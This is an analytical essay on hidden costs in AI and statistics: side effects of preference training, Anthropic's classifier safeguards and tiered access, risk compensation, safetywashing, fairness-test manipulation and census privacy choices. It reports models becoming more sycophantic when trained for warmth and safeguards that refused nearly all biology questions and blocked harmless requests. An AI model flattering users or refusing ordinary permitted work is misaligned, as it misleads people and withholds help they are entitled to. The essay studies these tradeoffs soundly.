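The side effects of preference training are easier to interpret when they concern something users clearly want, such as variety. Kirk and colleagues, in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), found that reinforcement learning from human feedback helped models handle unfamiliar requests but made their answers much less varied than fine-tuning on examples did. A benchmark that grades one answer at a time won't detect this loss, because a story idea may be excellent on its own even if a class of thirty students all get nearly the same one.

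Switching to another company's model may not add much variety. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues found that different models often gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang and colleagues traced part of this sameness to human raters, who prefer familiar-sounding text. But models seem to retain more variety than they usually show. In the same study, asking a model for several answers, with a probability for each, made its creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied.

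Preference training can also damage calibration. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy on a set of multiple-choice questions grew from less than one percentage point to about seven after this training. A model can answer just as many questions correctly and still become less useful to a doctor who relies on its confidence to decide what to check. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier's blended models also recovered much of the calibration lost in training.

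A change of tone can make a model less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute trained five models to sound warmer, then asked them about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories. Error rates rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by about 12 points when the user expressed sadness. The warmer models were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief.

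Models trained to sound warmer made more errors, yet they did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. A company that checked only those tests could have concluded that warmth had no downside. Training models to sound colder didn't cause a similar rise in errors, which suggests that warmth was the cause rather than the extra training. The people most affected are those who turn to a chatbot when upset, and they may be the least likely to notice a mistake.

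### Moving safety outside the model

A developer can avoid some of these side effects by leaving the model unchanged and adding *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for forbidden content. A test of the model by itself would then show no loss of ability. But the classifiers use computing power and sometimes block harmless requests.

Anthropic has considerably reduced both the extra computing power its jailbreak classifiers need and the refusals of ordinary requests they cause. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version cut the success rate of test jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but needed 23.7% more computing power and raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the successor needed about 1% more computing power and had a refusal rate of 0.05%.

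Then the models became more capable, and Anthropic decided to block much more. It released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that pass certain requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them. Anthropic calls this a *fallback*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) said the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests but triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

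Interruption rates differ greatly between users, which that average doesn't show. If 40 of 1,000 sessions concern biology and the safeguards interrupt all 40 and no others, the overall rate is 4%. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that outside testers found a similar pattern. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. It published one set of scores that included the weaker model's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure, so readers could see how much the safeguards changed the scores.

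Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology questions to Fable 5. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company's tests showed the model could give someone developing a biological weapon abilities they couldn't find elsewhere. Anthropic said that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the release for everyone by weeks or months.

Even an accurate classifier makes many mistakes when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose one biology request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches 95% of these while wrongly stopping 1% of the others. Out of a million requests, it would stop 95 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. A company might still accept this if a single missed request could contribute to a catastrophe. But users of Claude Fable 5 noticed such mistakes. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*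 (Constantin, 2026) describes harmless requests that stopped sessions mid-task, and a joke that the model wouldn't explain how babies are made.

The table gives Anthropic's published figures in order. The units differ, so readers can't use them to tell whether the overall burden on users has fallen since 2025.

| Safeguard | Extra computing power | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| First classifiers (2025) | 23.7% | 0.38 points more refusals of ordinary requests |
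| Second version (early 2026) | About 1% | Refusals of 0.05% of requests |
| Fable 5 at launch (June 2026) | Not given | Triggered in under 5% of sessions |
| Fable 5 after the August update | Not given | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks than at launch |
| Fable 5.1 | Not given | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per coding session than before |

For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it. The company said the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests, but didn't give a rate. In August it reported 85% fewer biology fallbacks across its products, but Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applies the 85% to harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology. If half of the original fallbacks had come from professional research, which the safeguards still redirect, an 85% cut in the other half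 would reduce the total by only about 43%.

The 60% figure similarly combines two changes. The classifiers became more precise, and Anthropic started allowing Fable 5.1 to look for weaknesses in software, though not to develop ways of exploiting them. The second change makes the model more useful to people who defend computer systems, but it isn't purely a technical gain because it comes from a new judgement about which risks to accept.

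Safeguards can also reduce privacy, because a company that looks for misuse may need to keep records of what customers ask. Anthropic says a new system will give business customers "complete privacy" and still detect misuse. The customers will store the records on their own cloud systems, and by default their own staff will do any human review. This may suit a bank that doesn't want outsiders reading its data, but the bank takes on the work of storing and reviewing the records.

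### Who gets the full model?

Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 were the same model, but Mythos had looser safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of programming tasks, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. Fable's stricter safeguards therefore lowered its score by about five points without changing the model's parameters. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing both scores, because a company could advertise the higher one while selling most people the lower-scoring version.

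Anthropic has continued this arrangement with the models it released in November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Organizations doing beneficial work in these fields can apply for Mythos through verification programmes. The conflict between usefulness and misuse remains, but how Anthropic handles it now depends partly on who is asking.

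The case for this is strongest when the text of a request can't reveal its purpose. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against, so their questions may look just like an attacker's. But a company can check whether a laboratory exists and does vaccine research. In cybersecurity, early access also lets defenders find and repair weaknesses before attackers have equally capable models.

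Checking users has disadvantages besides the loss of privacy. Approving an organization doesn't guarantee that all its employees are trustworthy. Restricted access also limits outside scrutiny. Independent testers couldn't evaluate Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, so the public had to rely largely on Anthropic and its partners for evidence about it.

Admission can also depend on things unrelated to a person's intentions. When Mythos 5.1 came out, only some American organizations could use it, although Anthropic said it was working with the US government to admit more partners at home and abroad. Governments can also restrict the general version. Poireault reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026) that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 returned in July 2026 after American export controls. A virologist in Nairobi might therefore have to wait for a decision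 in Washington, even if nobody doubts her work.

Access has widened since then. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page says the model is open to vetted life scientists and cyberdefenders, and describes expanding an earlier security programme to about 150 more organizations in over fifteen countries. Most people outside these programmes lose little, because they rarely ask about viruses or software attacks and still get an answer from a capable model when they do. People who do legitimate work in these fields but have no institution to vouch for them lose more, such as a volunteer who maintains free software that thousands of companies use.

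## Does a cheaper safety method make the world safer?

When Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers became more precise, the company started letting Fable 5.1 look for weaknesses in software. A developer that gets better at safety can release the same system at lower risk or use the improvement to release a more powerful one. Economists call the second response *risk compensation*, which means taking more risk because an activity has become safer.

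### A model of one developer

Suppose a developer chooses how capable a system to release. If its capability is *c* and the developer's skill at safety is *s*, the chance of a serious accident is *c*²/(2*s*). The developer gains *c* from the release and loses *L* if there is an accident, so its expected payoff is

*c* − *L* × *c*²/(2*s*)

Each small increase in capability adds the same benefit but more expected loss than the one before. The developer does best at *c* = *s*/*L*, where the added benefit equals the added expected loss. The chance of an accident is then *s*/(2*L*²), which rises with safety skill.

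For example, if *L* is 10 and *s* is 1, the developer chooses a capability of 0.1 and the risk is 0.5%. Researchers then find a method that doubles *s*. The risk would fall to 0.25% if the system stayed the same, but the developer now chooses a capability of 0.2, which raises the risk to 1%.

| Safety skill | Risk if capability stays at 0.1 | Risk if the developer chooses freely | Risk if capability can't exceed 0.2 |
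|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.125% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 0.06% | 4% | 0.25% |

The developer could truthfully announce that its new method halves the risk at any given level of capability. But if it didn't mention that it had also doubled capability, this would be a relocated tradeoff, whose downside falls on anyone an accident might harm.

A higher risk can still be worth taking. Suppose everyone shares the benefit *c*, and an accident harms only the developer. Doubling *s* then raises the total expected payoff from 0.05 to 0.10. But if an accident does 30 units of harm and the developer bears only 10 of them, doubling *s* lowers the total expected payoff from −0.05 to −0.10. In this model, better safety skill makes the world worse off whenever the total harm is more than twice what the developer bears.

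The increase in risk depends on the assumption that each unit of capability is worth as much as the last. If each *doubling* of capability were worth the same amount instead, a developer starting at 0.1 would move only to 0.14, and the risk would stay at 0.5%. If the benefits levelled off even faster, the risk would fall. The model also assumes that the method works equally well at every level of capability and that the developer can respond immediately. If a more capable system takes a year to build, the risk is 0.25% until then.

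### What other models find

In *Notes on risk compensation*, the economist Philip Trammell studies a similar developer whose accident would be an existential catastrophe. The chance of survival is e<sup>−*C*/*S*</sup>, where *C* is capability and *S* is safety work. The developer values survival at *C* + *k*, where *k* is how much better it considers life without AI than the catastrophe. Its best choice is *C* = *S* − *k*, or zero if that is negative. If *k* is 1, the developer builds nothing when *S* is 1, so there is no risk. When *S* is 2, it builds a system that leaves a 61% chance of survival, and when *S* is 4 the chance falls to 47%. But if *k* is zero, the chance is 37% however much safety work people do.

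Trammell also tries a risk of *C*²/*S*, which has the same shape as the risk in the table. With *k* at zero, the developer always accepts a risk of one third. The result differs from the table's because this developer can lose only the benefits of its own system. The developer in the table would lose 100 times what it first stood to gain, so it starts out very cautious and has more room to expand.

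Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a model by Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and three colleagues in which companies trade safety against performance. In this model, competition can wipe out the benefit of a safety breakthrough, because each company uses it to build a riskier system that might beat its rivals. Once more performance becomes prohibitively expensive, further safety improvements always reduce risk, as in the last column of the table. The model can also produce a net increase in risk, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. It requires a particular rule for who wins the race and a safety method that works at every level of performance. The one-developer model also makes the second assumption, so its doubled risk is a possible result but not necessarily a typical one.

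In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states racing to deploy a dangerous technology. Each can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker and safer one, or wait. In one example with fairly low hostility, neither state uses the most powerful version if its chance of causing a disaster is above about 20%, even when the two are level in the race. Between 17% and 20%, they use it only if they are level, and below 17% they always use it. A safety improvement that lowers the chance of disaster from 21% to 16% can therefore increase the overall danger, although a much larger improvement would reduce it.

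Safety improvements start to help sooner when the states are more hostile, because both states are already willing to take large risks. Similarly, Modeling Cooperation notes that safety research may help most when companies care little about safety. A company that already releases the most capable system it can cannot respond by taking more risk.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, questions whether fear of an accident restrains competitors at all. If a catastrophe would hurt both rivals whoever caused it, holding back protects neither. In Tan's model of a winner-takes-all race, the size of the catastrophe therefore cancels out of the decision to deploy. It cancels out completely only if holding back doesn't make a catastrophe less likely. A cautious company may still reduce the danger, for example if its rival needs another year and uses the time for testing.

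### Cars, racing drivers and aeroplanes

The best-known evidence for risk compensation comes from the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Later researchers found especially strong effects in NASCAR racing.

But the effect is often much smaller. Slate's *The insidious idea about “safety” that keeps putting us in danger* argues that tests of the hypothesis usually give ambiguous results or contradict it. It adds that the idea gained popularity as American motorcycle associations were campaigning against compulsory helmets. Even Trammell, who thinks the effect can more than cancel a safety gain, says measured safety efforts usually seem to help.

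Trammell suggests the size of the effect depends on how much people could gain from taking more risk. A racing driver may win by going slightly faster, whereas airline passengers would gain little from a recklessly flown plane. Early improvements in aviation probably increased the number of crashes, because hardly anyone would have flown in planes as dangerous as the Wright brothers' prototypes. Once flying was common, further improvements made each flight much safer.

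One reader objected that AI developers weren't holding back much, so better safety methods would have little restraint to loosen. Trammell largely agreed, but expected this to change as systems became more powerful. Some developers do now hold back. Anthropic, for example, restricts access to Mythos, and a better safeguard could lead it to admit more users. If the safeguard worked well enough, the public could still be safer while benefiting more.

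### Did preference training mainly speed up AI?

Some critics think AI companies have already used a safety method in this way. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the preference training behind InstructGPT, also helped make ChatGPT polite and useful enough for the public. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) calls such alignment work "market-supplied safety", because companies pay for it to make their products more attractive. He argues that it speeds up the development of dangerous capabilities without preparing society for them. Armies or criminals can also adapt these techniques to build models with fewer restrictions.

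Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, defends the work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He thinks researchers needed working basic methods before they could make much progress on harder alignment problems. He also thinks RLHF sped up AI development only slightly, because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and companies would have adopted RLHF eventually.

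Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He estimated that ChatGPT's success amounted to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and credited most of it to RLHF. Christiano replied that people were also responding to a better underlying model and an easier way to use it. But he accepted that $10 billion might be 2–5% of a broad measure of annual AI investment, and guessed that without ChatGPT's release, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka thought the effect could be larger, because this money would go more directly towards powerful AI and might intensify the race.

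They also disagreed about how good the alternatives were. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved so badly that Habryka considered it commercially unviable. He took this as evidence that companies needed RLHF, but his argument relied on someone else's guess that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF on Sydney.

Another participant argued that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work couldn't have done much for safety. Christiano answered that doing something sooner, and in a different way, can matter a great deal. This is reasonable, but it applies to the harm as well. If his work brought RLHF forward by a year, researchers could study its failures and companies could sell better chatbots a year earlier. The estimates in weeks cover only the acceleration. Nobody in the exchange put a comparable figure on how much RLHF reduced the risk of a catastrophe,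 so we can't tell from the estimates which effect was larger.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

A company may also appear to have made its model safer when it has mainly made it more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how often this could happen. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, based on the pattern that best explained the differences in their results on tests of subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and the models' scores on each safety benchmark, where a higher score always meant safer behaviour.

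| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral judgements | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that people would prefer | 79% |
| GPQA | Difficult science questions, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 78% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33% |
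| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A developer could therefore expect better scores on the first four benchmarks just by training a larger model. Judging by the last row, more capable models were also more likely to flatter users.

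The choice of measure can matter as much as the subject being measured. Ren and colleagues scored the models' confidence on a general knowledge test in two ways. The Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, because it rewards correct answers as well as calibration. A measure of only the gap between confidence and accuracy had a 20.1% correlation.

An improvement on a safety benchmark can be useful even if the benchmark correlates highly with capability. Someone who asks a chatbot about vaccines is better off if it avoids common misconceptions, even if it does so only because it is more capable. But the score can't show that the company has become better at safety. In the one-developer model, such a benchmark might rise because *c* had increased, even if *s* hadn't changed and the risk was higher. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation doesn't prove a benchmark is good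 either, because it can measure something other than capability that still isn't useful.

These correlations describe differences between models, so they don't show what a particular safety method does. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) nevertheless uses them to represent how much alignment funding leaks into making AI more capable. In the paper's model, a fund for alignment research makes a race safer only if this leakage is small enough. That condition makes sense, but testing it would require tracking what developers do with the research.

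### Why low costs still matter

A safety method can't help if nobody uses it. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) explains that a safe system may lose to its rivals if it performs worse, costs more or arrives later. Expensive methods may also appeal only to the companies that need them least. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* argues that financial pressure may lead reckless companies to reject even convincing safety research, while leaders' values protect cautious companies from that pressure.

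Suppose a cautious company and a reckless one each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and a new method would cut each company's risk to 0.2%. If the method lowers performance by 10%, only the cautious company adopts it, and the two risks add up to 1.2%. If it lowers performance by 1%, both adopt it and the total is 0.4%. The reckless company probably won't respond by taking more risk, because it was already releasing the most capable system it could. However, Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* warns that the loss of usefulness may not be the main factor in whether a company adopts a safety measure.

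An *alignment windfall* is an investment that a company expects to help align very powerful AI and to raise its profits within about a year. For example, a company that sells an AI research assistant to scientists can attract customers by having the software break its work into steps they can check. Nobody has to persuade the company to develop this technique, which may later help people supervise more powerful systems. Regulation can create similar incentives by making unsafe products more expensive to sell.

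But a method can benefit the developer and still increase risk. In the one-developer model, doubling safety skill doubles the developer's payoff from 0.05 to 0.10, but it also doubles the risk. Trammell therefore recommends safety work that helps more with the systems companies were going to release anyway than with the more powerful systems they are holding back. Making the developer bear more of the harm can also preserve the safety gain. If *L* doubled from 10 to 20 when *s* doubled, the developer would leave capability at 0.1, and the risk would fall to 0.25%.

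## How can a claimed gain be tested, and who should set what remains?

A developer that announces a safer, fairer or more private system usually has figures to support the claim, and the figures are often correct. An outsider still has to find out whether the gain would survive under other conditions and whether somebody else is paying for it. A good test has seven steps:

1. Run the old and new systems at many settings and compare their whole frontiers. A new system can do better at one setting and worse at others.
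2. Give both systems the same data, computing power and staff time. Otherwise the extra resources may explain the gain.
3. Measure the results on people whose records played no part in building or choosing the system, because a model can memorize the records it has seen.
4. Report each group's results separately, since an average can hide a loss.
5. Vary every setting and definition that someone could reasonably have chosen differently. The result may depend on one of them.
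6. If the claim concerns privacy or security, have skilled people attack the system, and tell them how it works. Real attackers may find out anyway.
7. Measure again after release, because the users or the system may have changed.

Suppose a company sells a new filter that stops harmful requests to a chatbot. Both the new filter and the old one can be made more or less strict, and making either one stricter also stops more harmless requests.

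| Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests stopped by the old filter | Harmless requests stopped by the new filter |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 1% |
| 90% | 3% | 2% |
| 97% | 6% | 10% |

The company can truthfully advertise the result in the middle row, but a customer who needs to stop 97% of harmful requests should keep the old filter. The company could also create a false gain by trying 100 configurations of the new filter but only the default configuration of the old one, so equal resources should include equal tuning effort.

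### A perfect rule that is useless

Laufer and colleagues prove how misleading a test can be if it uses only data that people have already seen. They imagine a court comparing a lender's model with a supposedly fairer one. The lender's old records show who repaid, so the court can use them to measure accuracy. It can't do this for recent applicants, because loans take years to repay and rejected applicants never get the chance. But it can already compare recent approval rates for men and women, so it might measure accuracy on the old data and disparity on the new.

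The absurd rule mentioned earlier gets a perfect result on both, as long as no two applicants are identical. It copies the known outcome for everyone in the old records and approves everyone else, so the approval rate in the new data is 100% for both men and women.

A lender that used this rule would lend to every new applicant. The court can't solve the problem just by banning rules that memorize, because some ordinary methods memorize too. For example, a program that copies the outcome of the most similar past applicant is always right about the applicants it was built from.

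Laufer and colleagues conclude that a court should ask how well a model will probably do on future applicants. Developers usually estimate this with data they have set aside, but by the time of a lawsuit both sides may have examined all the data. The court then has to rely on clues, such as whether the alternative is much more complicated than the lender's model. Laufer and colleagues accept that this leaves room for judgment, because they think no purely numerical definition of a fairer alternative can work.

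### D-hacking

A developer can get a misleading result without building anything so absurd. *P-hacking* is the practice of trying many scientific analyses and reporting the one that looks statistically significant. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) describes a similar problem with discrimination, in which a developer tries many models or tests and reports one that happens to look fair.

Researchers trained four common types of model on mortgage data from Boston, using software meant to reduce the gap in approval rates between men and women. They repeated this with ten random splits of the data into training and test records.

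| Type of model | Average gap over ten divisions | Gap on one chosen division |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.6 points | 12.8 points |
| Logistic regression | 20.1 points | 6.7 points |
| Random forest | 9.5 points | 10.9 points |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 points | 8.4 points |

Logistic regression was by far the least fair on average, but a developer could present it as the fairest by showing only the chosen division. Someone who tested each model only once could reach the same wrong conclusion without meaning to mislead anyone.

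Averaging over many divisions of the data doesn't help if the model's future users differ from the people in the data. In another test, Black and colleagues trained models on records from Boston's Suffolk County and applied them to a more rural area nearby. The gap for logistic regression rose from 8.7 points to 30.6, but its accuracy also rose, from 82% to 92%, so a bank that monitored only accuracy would have concluded that the model had improved.

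Black and colleagues want developers to document every analysis and register their fairness tests in advance. Plaintiffs can also D-hack. Laufer and colleagues describe a firm that chose between two models that looked equally fair before release. If later data happen to favor the rejected model, a plaintiff can present it as the alternative the firm should have used, although the firm couldn't have known that when it chose.

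### A statistical test for fairness improvements

*Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (Auerbach, Liang and colleagues, 2024) presents a test that makes such manipulation harder. The test checks whether an organization could make its algorithm fairer without making it less accurate for either of two groups.

1. Divide the records randomly in half.
2. Use one half to find a candidate replacement, by any method.
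3. Use the other half to check three claims: the candidate is more accurate for the first group, more accurate for the second, and has a smaller gap between them. Calculate a p-value for each, which is the chance of seeing such a large improvement if there were really none. Keep the largest of the three p-values, because all three claims have to hold.
4. Repeat this with new random divisions and take the median p-value. To keep the risk of a false finding at or below 5%, accept the improvement only if the median is below 2.5%.

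The repetition matters because an analyst could secretly run a single-division test many times and report the best result. Across 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false finding, the chance of at least one false finding is 64%. The median p-value from seven divisions is low only if at least four of the seven are low. Auerbach and colleagues prove that using enough divisions makes this manipulation less likely to succeed, and that seven are enough if the p-values are independent. Real divisions share records, so their p-values are related and more than seven may be needed.

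They applied the test to the hospital software that used the cost of care to measure patients' needs. They measured both accuracy and fairness by how many chronic illnesses the selected patients had the following year. In one of seven divisions, a new model raised the average from 6.3 to 7.4 for selected Black patients and from 5.1 to 7.4 for selected white patients. It chose sicker patients from both groups and almost closed the gap between them. Overall, the test gave strong evidence that the hospital could reduce the gap by 64% without losing accuracy.

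When Auerbach and colleagues instead defined accuracy as selecting patients with higher costs, they couldn't establish such an improvement. A hospital that insisted on this definition could say that the test had found no fairer alternative, but one might still exist, because the search may have been too weak or used too little data. More importantly, a court can't use the test to decide whether predicting costs is a legitimate goal.

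### Changing the settings and attacking the system

A developer can also choose which groups and definitions of fairness to report. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes how someone could add traits such as age to the analysis or remove them, or try different definitions until the system satisfies one. With 10 traits and 10 definitions, there are 100 results to choose from.

In a *multiverse analysis*, researchers list the reasonable options for each decision and test every combination. Five decisions with three options each would produce 243 results, and a reader could see whether the system looks fair in most of them or only a few. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) applied this method to a model that predicts whether people have public health insurance. The same model could get vastly different fairness scores depending only on how the researchers evaluated it.

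An attack can disprove a privacy claim but can't prove one. Suppose a company says its model is differentially private with an ε of 1 and a δ of zero. By definition, an attacker trying to tell whose records are in the data can flag people who are in it at most e (about 2.7) times as often as people who aren't. If many trials show rates of 20% and 1%, the ratio is 20, so ε must be at least ln 20, or about 3, and the company has made a mistake somewhere. If the attack fails, the company still needs a proof and someone to check that its software matches the proof.

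Even a thorough test requires someone to decide what is worth paying for. Hays and colleagues use the cost of training another model and the value of a smaller gap to decide when to stop searching for a fairer one. If training costs $10 and the firm values each percentage-point reduction at $1,000, it can stop once it expects another model to narrow the gap by less than 0.01 points. American law gives no clear figure. The federal housing department said in 2020 that firms didn't have to accept "materially greater costs", and in 2023 that some extra cost doesn't rule out an alternative.

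### Who chose epsilon for the 2020 census?

The US Census Bureau had to make such a choice for the whole country. It must publish detailed counts so that states can redraw electoral districts, but publishing census data that identify a person is a crime. Since 1990 the Bureau had protected people partly by swapping some records between places. Its researchers then used the tables from the 2010 census to reconstruct a record for every resident, matched the records to commercial data, and correctly identified about one person in six. Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, two population researchers, objected that much of this apparent success could be due to chance.

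The Bureau decided to use differential privacy for the 2020 census. A committee of its senior officials, the Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee, set ε. The Bureau applied the new method to 2010 data and published the results so people could comment. The total ε was 6 in the version released in 2019 and 12.2 in the April 2021 version. In June 2021, after users asked for more accuracy, the committee chose 19.61 for the redistricting data.

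On its own, an ε of 19.61 allows the odds to change by a factor of about 330 million, which is hardly a guarantee. But the Bureau divided this total among many tables and levels of geography, so a single count reveals far less. It also published each state's total population without noise, and ε doesn't cover those figures.

Some critics thought the data would still be too inaccurate. Alabama sued, arguing that it was entitled to accurate counts for drawing its districts, but a panel of federal judges refused to block the plan. *The Use of Differential Privacy for Census Data and Its Impact on Redistricting* (Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) found that the April version tended to undercount racially and politically mixed precincts. The random noise was as likely to raise a count as to lower it. The bias came from later adjustments, which ε alone does not reveal and which the Bureau made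 partly to avoid publishing negative population counts.

### Can economists calculate the right epsilon?

Abowd and Schmutte (2018), in *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices*, argue that computer science can show which combinations of privacy and accuracy are possible, but not which one to choose. John Abowd was the Census Bureau's chief scientist, though the paper doesn't represent the Bureau's views. Everyone in a census gets the same ε and the same statistics, so people can't buy different amounts of privacy as they can with food. Economists call such things *public goods*. Abowd and Schmutte want the government to choose the point where a little more accuracy is worth as much to society as the privacy lost to get it.

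The main example is federal funding for about 13,000 school districts. Each district's funding depends on how many disadvantaged children live there, so noise in these counts sends money to the wrong districts.

| ε | Typical error in a district's funding | Error per student |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $63,000 | $18 |
| 2.52 | $2,509 | 70 cents |
| 4.74 | $1,334 | 38 cents |

To find the best ε, they assume that the harm from lost privacy is $1,400 × ε per child, based on the average cost of identity theft. They measure the harm from misdirected money by the square of the error. With equal weights, the best ε is 2.52. If privacy gets about 15% as much weight as accuracy, because bad allocations affect the whole population, the best ε is 4.74.

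But "equal weights" here means that a dollar of lost privacy counts as much as one *squared* dollar of misdirected money. Doing the same calculation in cents changes the best ε from 2.52 to 11.7, although nothing about the schools or the children has changed. The choice of unit is therefore a hidden parameter. Abowd and Schmutte call the example simple and stylized, and their general point still holds, since any ε implies some weighting of privacy against accuracy. Calculating the right ε would take much better evidence about what people want.

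They also describe a change that could avoid part of the choice between accuracy and privacy. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) calculates national economic statistics from tables that the Census Bureau has already altered to protect businesses. If the BEA used the confidential records and protected only its final figures, those figures could be more accurate and more private. The government should look for such improvements before arguing about ε.

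### The ban on noise

In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees both bureaus, took much of the decision away from them. Its order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), bans adding noise to any of their statistics. According to the text quoted in Desfontaines's *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, the bureaus should prefer "coarsening", which includes rounding numbers and merging categories, and withhold figures only as a last resort. The agencies had previously made most of these decisions themselves, according to the DC Sociological Society's *Update on Commerce Department data confidentiality policy* (2026).

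The order has some appeal. Adding noise deliberately makes published counts inaccurate, and many people who use data about small places had complained about this. A department led by a cabinet member under an elected president also has a better claim to make value judgments than an internal committee of statisticians.

However, coarsening doesn't remove the conflict. *An American privacy emergency* (Dwork 2026), a post opposing the order that was also signed by other researchers, gives an example of how coarsening can fail. Suppose two towns in a county each have one brewery and one bottling company. To hide the size of each firm, the government publishes only combined figures, such as 55 beer workers in the first town and 70 brewery workers in the county. If the first town's brewery publicly reports 40 employees, anyone can work out that the bottling company there has 15 and the other brewery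 has 30. The government could merge the categories further, but then someone thinking of opening a brewery would learn little about the market.

By August 2026, the order had indefinitely delayed data from the large annual American Community Survey, according to APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products" (DAO 216-26)* (2026). That month, the Census Bureau's leaders said they were not discontinuing any products (Hart, *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, 2026). A 12-person board inside the Bureau now applies the order. The board has also classed swapping as forbidden noise, according to North Carolina's budget office (OSBM, 2026).

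The order specifies the method but not how much privacy people should have. Someone still has to decide whether to round to the nearest 5 or the nearest 100, and rounding has no single published number like ε for the privacy that remains. The Tax Policy Center's *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* notes that the 2020 method let the Bureau report its effects on data quality more openly than before. The Data Foundation's *Department of Commerce’s Order on Disclosure Avoidance* recommends clear lines between policy and technical decisions, because a policy choice can "hide inside technical work" and a policy can demand more than any method can deliver. Under that division, elected officials could set goals for accuracy and risk, and statisticians could choose the method and report openly if the goals are incompatible.

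### Publishing the settings

Companies make similar choices with less scrutiny. In 2017, Tang and colleagues examined the Mac data-collection software that Apple had described as differentially private and found that the total ε could reach 16 per day. An ε that looks modest for a single report gives little long-term protection if the company collects new reports every day.

Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan (2019), in *Differential Privacy in Practice*, interviewed people using differential privacy and found no consensus on how to choose ε. They proposed a public "Epsilon Registry", where organizations would describe their systems, the values of ε they use and their reasons for choosing them. Companies could learn from each other's choices, and journalists could ask why one company's ε was ten times its rival's. The registry would make unusual choices much easier to notice, but it couldn't show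 which ε is right, and companies might copy a bad standard from one another.

Secrecy has little technical justification here. Abowd and Schmutte stress that an agency can publish everything about a differentially private method except the random numbers without weakening its privacy guarantee. By contrast, the Bureau kept important details of swapping secret to protect people.

NIST's 2025 guidelines on evaluating differential privacy explain why a registry would need to record more than ε. They arrange the parts of a privacy claim in a pyramid. At the top are ε and the unit it protects, such as a person or a single document. These depend on a correct algorithm and correct software, which in turn depend on who can see the raw data and how securely the organization stores it. A small ε for the published results doesn't protect people if a thief can copy their original records.

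### Why institutions hide these choices

An official who publishes a setting may have to defend it to the people it harms. In *Tragic Choices* (1978), the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt study how societies allocate scarce things that people need to survive, deciding both how much to provide and who gets it. Openly letting some people die to save money would contradict a society's belief that life is beyond price, so societies tend to choose methods that make the conflict less visible, such as a jury that doesn't have to give reasons or a medical standard that also happens to limit demand.

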